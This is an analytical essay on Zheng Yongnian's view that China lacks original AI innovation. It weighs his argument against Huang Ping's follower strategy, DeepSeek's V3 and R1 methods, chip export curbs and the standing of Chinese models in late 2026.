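The boldest proposal was a "super Temasek", named after Singapore's state-owned investment company. It would pool the investment funds of the nine mainland cities, which held more than 840 billion yuan in 2022, with government money from Hong Kong and Macau. Professional managers would invest according to each city's strengths, so that cities stopped luring companies away from each other. This might well reduce waste, but one giant fund is an odd way to encourage risky ideas, because founders it rejects have fewer other investors to approach. American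 venture capital works partly because investors disagree, so an idea that one rejects may be funded by another.

Hong Kong has since become more useful to Chinese AI companies. Zhipu and MiniMax, two loss-making developers of language models, listed there in January 2026. Listings like these let early investors sell, which makes them more willing to back the next start-up. But the two companies come from Beijing and Shanghai, so Hong Kong's market can serve the whole country without making its own region a centre of invention.

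### Was ChatGPT a zero-to-one invention?

Zheng's diagnosis depends on distinguishing zero-to-one innovation from one-to-ten, which is difficult with ChatGPT because its three key techniques all existed before it. Zhang Xi, Yang Xiaoshan and Xu Changsheng (2023), in *ChatGPT及生成式人工智能现状及未来发展方向*, identify these as pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text; in-context learning, which lets it pick up a task from the user's request; and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI had already used for InstructGPT. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had published a method of learning from human preferences in 2017, using Atari games and simulated robots.

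Bi Qi, chief expert at China Telecom, told the Global Times in February 2023 that ChatGPT was a natural evolution, not a technical breakthrough. He still thought America was well ahead in research, with China close behind in industry. In *大型语言模型行业图谱*, a Tsinghua University report, Zhu and Liu (2024) trace ChatGPT back through five stages of research to early expert systems. They credit its success to technical advances, a change of strategy at OpenAI, a great deal of money and powerful computers.

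Zheng's definition of zero-to-one innovation doesn't settle whether to judge an invention by its parts or by what it newly lets ordinary people do. ChatGPT looks like one-to-ten by the first test and zero-to-one by the second. Very little would ever pass the first test, since even the transformer used earlier ideas. A critic could apply the first test to Chinese products and the second to American ones, and would then always rank China behind.

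A better test of going from zero to one is whether anyone had already shown that the product would work. By this test, OpenAI counts even though it used known parts, and most Chinese chatbots of 2023 do not count. Zheng cares so much about patient investors because the first company to try something takes a risk that its imitators avoid.

The test creates a problem for his theory because it separates originality from basic research. A country could double its spending on basic science and still have no company willing to try an unproven product. It could also do very well by perfecting what others have proved, which is roughly the strategy the scholar Huang Ping recommends for China in Farquharson's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*.

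## How were his arguments received, and do they hold after DeepSeek?

Zheng has no known 2023 commentary on ChatGPT, so the few people who responded to him directly were discussing his December 2022 speech or his 2023 work on the middle technology trap. Jiang's *China’s ChatGPT quandary the result of a lack of vision*, a South China Morning Post report, quotes researchers who were commenting on ChatGPT, not on Zheng. He would probably agree with their complaints, but that isn't evidence that he influenced them.

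### Responses to Zheng himself

Zheng's rating of Chinese technology at four to seven out of ten set off "much controversy" in China, according to Farquharson, who introduced Huang Ping's 2025 essay for the newsletter Sinification. Zheng (2023) set the goal at "above 8" in *How can China avoid the middle-technology trap?*. Huang describes Chinese experts who think the country is already there and could support a separate global technology system, but he sides with Zheng. His team spent two years studying research institutes and companies in the Greater Bay Area and in Jiangsu and Zhejiang provinces, and the scientists and businesspeople there rated Chinese technology much lower than public opinion did. This evidence is useful, but Huang isn't neutral, since he works at the school where Zheng is dean.

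In his introduction to *Western Ideological Exhaustion and China's Trump Opportunity* (2025), a translation of two articles by Zheng, Farquharson writes that some people in China see Zheng as a "Western" academic. Zheng trained in America and has long wanted a more open economy. This reputation could hurt a commentator in China, which may be one reason he uses so much Party vocabulary.

Pekingnology treats the vocabulary as a tactic for influencing a slogan's meaning before it is settled. In September 2022, the newsletter had translated another of Zheng's arguments for openness, a thinly veiled criticism of an article from a state research institution. Many readers had taken that article as a defence of the Ming and Qing dynasties' closed-door policy.

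This reading is plausible, but it can make Zheng sound more like a dissident than he is. His 2025 articles attack Western liberalism at much greater length than lip service would require. He may believe in both a strong Chinese state and openness to foreign ideas.

Zheng disagrees on substance with the people who say China "wins twice" when the West closes its doors. In the December 2022 speech, he set out their case before mocking it. They think China will soon make whatever America refuses to sell, and more cheaply as its research improves and its consumer market grows, so it has no reason to fear isolation or make large concessions. Zheng admitted that this view had a big audience. He answered that most original technology still came from the West, so isolation would cut China off from the newest work, and he recommended opening up even if America didn't reciprocate.

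Later events gave his opponents some support. According to China Daily's summary, Roach argued in July 2025 that American limits on chip sales had pushed China to develop its own AI chips. Both sides could be partly right, because a blockade can speed up Chinese work on a particular product and still leave China worse off overall.

### Huang Ping's case for going from one to ten

Huang accepts Zheng's diagnosis and rejects part of the remedy. In his essay, which the *Greater Bay Area Review* published on 16 September 2025, he agrees that China is weak at original breakthroughs, but he thinks it can do well in AI without fixing this. He argues that China only needs to avoid losing the contest that America wants to win. It can do this by staying close enough to the leaders that they can't pull away, and by using its factories and huge market to make AI cheap and reliable.

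He therefore warns against spending too much on basic research. He thinks anxiety about foreign chokeholds on technology has led officials to put large sums into basic research, and that many applied projects have been labelled as such to get the money and have produced only papers. He also argues that foreign governments block technologies but can't block basic science, because knowledge gets out. He wants the state to act mainly as a customer. Hospitals, schools, transport systems and state-owned companies would buy AI products, including immature ones, and developers would improve them as they were used. Private companies would decide what to build, and local governments would have more freedom to back them.

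This is a more practical plan than waiting for basic research to produce results, but it depends on foreigners continuing to share what they discover. American companies publish less than they did in 2017, and a follower can't read the training method of a closed model. Huang might reply that engineers can often work out a method once they know that it works, and DeepSeek's history gives him some support.

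His explanation for the weakness is less convincing. Following Wu Guosheng, a philosopher of science at Tsinghua University, he blames a culture that values useful knowledge over knowledge for its own sake. But Chinese-born researchers raised in that culture do plenty of original work in American laboratories. Zheng made much the same point as a joke in March 2025, when he said that the AI race was really between China and people from his home province, Zhejiang, who live in America. If the same people are more original in America, institutions, money and computing power probably matter more than culture.

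Huang does keep one of Zheng's remedies. He wants China to stay "unilaterally open", a phrase Farquharson traces to Zheng, because Chinese companies that sell applications need foreign customers. For Zheng, openness is also how a country gets original ideas.

### What Zheng said about AI from 2024

In *Zheng Yongnian*, a 2024 Geopolitechs interview, Zheng compared technological development to a car that needs both an engine and brakes. America had the engine, with its lead in large models and algorithms, but almost no federal regulation to act as brakes. China had better brakes and an advantage in applying big data, and its next task was to work on its engine. He thought each country could learn from the other, and that America "especially" should learn from Chinese regulation. He also thought China had a good chance of overtaking America in commercial applications.

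DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. When Xiakedao interviewed Zheng about it in early February, he called the excitement a "victory of open source". He argued that every technology contains small errors, that even the cleverest person misses some, and that more people looking will find more. DeepSeek had built on published work and then published its own.

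Zheng was careful not to overstate how new R1 was, calling it a "milestone" improvement that had found another route in the direction American companies were already going. He added that a wholly new path would have been hard for others to copy and might have become a monopoly. That doesn't follow, because whether others can copy an invention depends mostly on what its owner discloses. The transformer was new, and others copied it because Google had published it.

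In the same interview he kept his "troika" of basic research, applied technology and finance. He praised Hangzhou for having talent and money in one place, with Zhejiang University playing something like Stanford's role. He also credited government-built infrastructure and the province's large middle class, which he thought was willing to make risky, long-term investments. He wanted more investment in young people and financial reform that restrained speculation and helped genuine venture capital.

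Seven weeks later, at the Boao Forum, an annual conference on the island of Hainan, he was much bolder. He told the Global Times (2025) that every latecomer imitates first, citing America, Japan and South Korea. China, he said, had now accumulated enough to turn to original work, and already had some. Within 10 to 15 years, he said, America might depend on Chinese technology in some fields. As evidence he offered his visits to companies in the Yangtze and Pearl River deltas, and what he called the "tip of the iceberg": DeepSeek, the robot maker Unitree and Nezha, the hero of a hit animated film. A list of successes can't show how original a country is, and he had just described DeepSeek as an improvement. His historical argument is better, but it weakens the idea of a trap. If latecomers "definitely" turn to originality once they have learned enough, China should need much less reform than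 he had called for in 2023.

By mid-2025 Zheng had also changed his mind about regulation, and he summed up the Chinese model as "overregulation and underdevelopment". He described a European friend whose EU-funded AI project turned out to be about AI ethics. He complained that Europe was studying the ethics of AI before it had developed its own, which he compared to planning how a child should grow up before it is born. He preferred the approach of Singapore and Vietnam, which let in Western social media platforms and, in his view, still governed them effectively.

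He repeated the complaint that September in an interview with the South China Morning Post, which Sinification republished as *Sinicising AI*. He said China's regulation fell between America's and Europe's, with "some overregulation", and gave the example of Manus, a start-up from Wuhan that had moved to Singapore. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research or booking travel with little supervision.

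Manus is a weak example because American restrictions also gave it strong reasons to leave. Its agent relied partly on Anthropic's Claude, which Anthropic doesn't offer in China. The American venture capital firm Benchmark had invested in Manus that spring, and the US Treasury then asked whether the deal broke new limits on investment in Chinese AI. Manus might well have moved even if Chinese regulation had been light, so it fits Zheng's complaint about decoupling at least as well as his complaint about Chinese officials.

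In the same interview, he qualified his praise of DeepSeek. He said it produces knowledge the same way ChatGPT does, by distilling what people feed into it, and that most of the best papers are in English, so Chinese scholars who relied on either would absorb Western social theories. He had argued in a May 2025 speech that AI can't create knowledge of the most abstract, philosophical kind, so people would have to create it themselves. He called for better Chinese scholarship in conversation with the West and warned against closing China off. He also complained that some economics textbooks had merely replaced "Western" with "Chinese" in the title.

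In a November 2025 article in the *Economic Daily*, Zheng still found gaps in all three parts of the troika and proposed special innovation zones in five cities, including Hangzhou.

Zheng dropped his claim that China lacks originality but kept his arguments for openness and the troika. He also went from recommending Chinese regulation to Americans to blaming it for Chinese stagnation. This second change is more surprising because he made it in about a year. The obvious event in between is Donald Trump's return to office and his cancellation of Joe Biden's executive order on AI. Zheng feared that new technologies would move to America if America alone deregulated.

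### What DeepSeek invented

DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, and published a technical paper on each. The V3 paper, from December 2024, is mostly about getting more out of limited hardware. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each small piece of text. It sends each piece to a few of its many "experts", specialised parts of the network. It also compresses its record of earlier text to save memory.

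The idea of experts dates from 1991, and the overall network is a transformer. DeepSeek had introduced its own version of the experts and the compression method in earlier models. V3 introduced a way to spread work evenly among the experts without the training penalty normally used for this, which can make a model worse. DeepSeek also showed that it could train a very large model using mostly 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process. It estimated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, based on 2.79 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour. That figure excludes salaries, earlier experiments and the price of the chips.

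The R1 paper, from January 2025, describes how DeepSeek trained a model to reason by giving it maths and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and training then made it more likely to produce the ones that scored above the group's average. If four of 16 answers were right, for example, training made the reasoning in those four more likely and the reasoning in the other 12 less likely. DeepSeek had published this method in 2024 as a variant of one that OpenAI researchers published in 2017. DeepSeek's version needs less computing power.

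DeepSeek trained a test version, R1-Zero, this way without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. Its score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 percent to 71 percent, and it learned to write longer answers and go back over its steps. Its reasoning was hard to read, so DeepSeek began R1's training with some worked examples.

OpenAI had already shown that such a product was possible when it released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. It said that it had used reinforcement learning, or training by reward, but kept the details secret. If zero-to-one means being first to show that a product works, the achievement belongs to o1 rather than R1. But DeepSeek still had to find a method that worked, and it was the first to show publicly that reward alone could teach this much reasoning.

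Wang Xingfu, a philosopher at Fudan University, wrote in a March 2025 contribution to a discussion of DeepSeek that the industry generally saw it as a technological innovation and not a scientific one. He also pointed out that DeepSeek didn't invent open release, which OpenAI had favoured at its founding and Meta had practised with its Llama models. The industry's view fits V3 well but understates R1-Zero, whose results answered a scientific question about how a model can learn to reason. Zheng's first description, a milestone improvement, seems about right for R1 as a product. His later claim that China has some originality is also defensible if it refers to methods.

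### Does DeepSeek fit his diagnosis?

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, shared Zheng's complaint. He told the Chinese business outlet Waves in July 2024 that the real gap between China and America was the difference between originality and imitation, and that China couldn't remain a follower forever. His remarks are good evidence that the zero-to-one complaint described a real problem, because he was running a laboratory, not defending a theory of great powers.

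Zheng's account of finance holds up less well. DeepSeek grew without venture capital. Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for it with profits from computerised stock trading, which is close to the speculative finance that Zheng wanted to restrain. Liang said in 2024 that the problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Zheng's account gets some support from a 2023 interview, in which Liang said that venture investors wanted quick commercial returns and were a poor match for a research laboratory. DeepSeek needed long-term funding, as Zheng's theory predicts, but one rich founder was enough to supply it.

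The evidence on talent also counts against his argument. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 DeepSeek researchers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had some American experience. China could evidently build a near-frontier laboratory without attracting the world's scientists, although in 2022 Zheng had treated attracting them as almost a condition of competing.

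His argument about open ideas holds up better. DeepSeek's researchers may have stayed in China, but they used foreign papers, foreign software and American chips. Other laboratories then learned from them, and the Beijing company Moonshot based its Kimi K2 model on the design of DeepSeek's V3. This is the cycle Zheng described in February 2025. As with the transformer paper, though, open publication does more to explain how followers catch up than why one country gets there first.

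### Chinese AI at the end of 2026

In December 2026 the strongest public models are American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. The research group Epoch AI estimated at the start of the year that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, and that every model to take the overall lead in that period was American. A steady gap means that Chinese laboratories have been improving about as fast as American ones, but have kept catching up without getting ahead.

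China does lead in open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which makes it the world's largest open-source model, according to Chen and Gu (2026) in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*. Size is a poor guide to quality, but a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees found that American companies were adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise (*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, The Record, November 2026). The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They called the use of these models a security risk and warned that removing them later would take years.

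Zheng predicted in March 2025 that America might come to rely on China in some fields within 10 to 15 years, and this looks like an early, partial case. But these companies mostly want a good model at a low price, which is the strength Huang describes, and they could want that even if every idea in the model came from elsewhere. Open-source models lead on price and adoption, but the best models are still closed.

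The performance gap doesn't measure originality very well either, because American companies have more computing power. A Chinese laboratory could have better ideas and still produce a weaker model. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) examines how a worse chip shortage could affect Chinese companies. They have used Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them, but since 19 November a new American rule has required licences for chips in centres that supply them with significant computing power. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to these chips entirely. Its researchers, investors and scientific culture would be unchanged, so for this company at least, chips limit progress more directly than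 anything in Zheng's troika.

Chips are also a problem for Huang's strategy. By his own account, Huawei's Ascend 910B achieved about 90 percent of the performance of Nvidia's A100, a 2020 chip, when running models. Others invented the AI chip long ago, so China's task is to make a known product as well as the best foreign companies do. This is the one-to-ten work at which Huang says China excels. The chip shortage fits Zheng's 2023 description of a country stuck below the top of existing technologies better than it fits his complaint about missing inventions.
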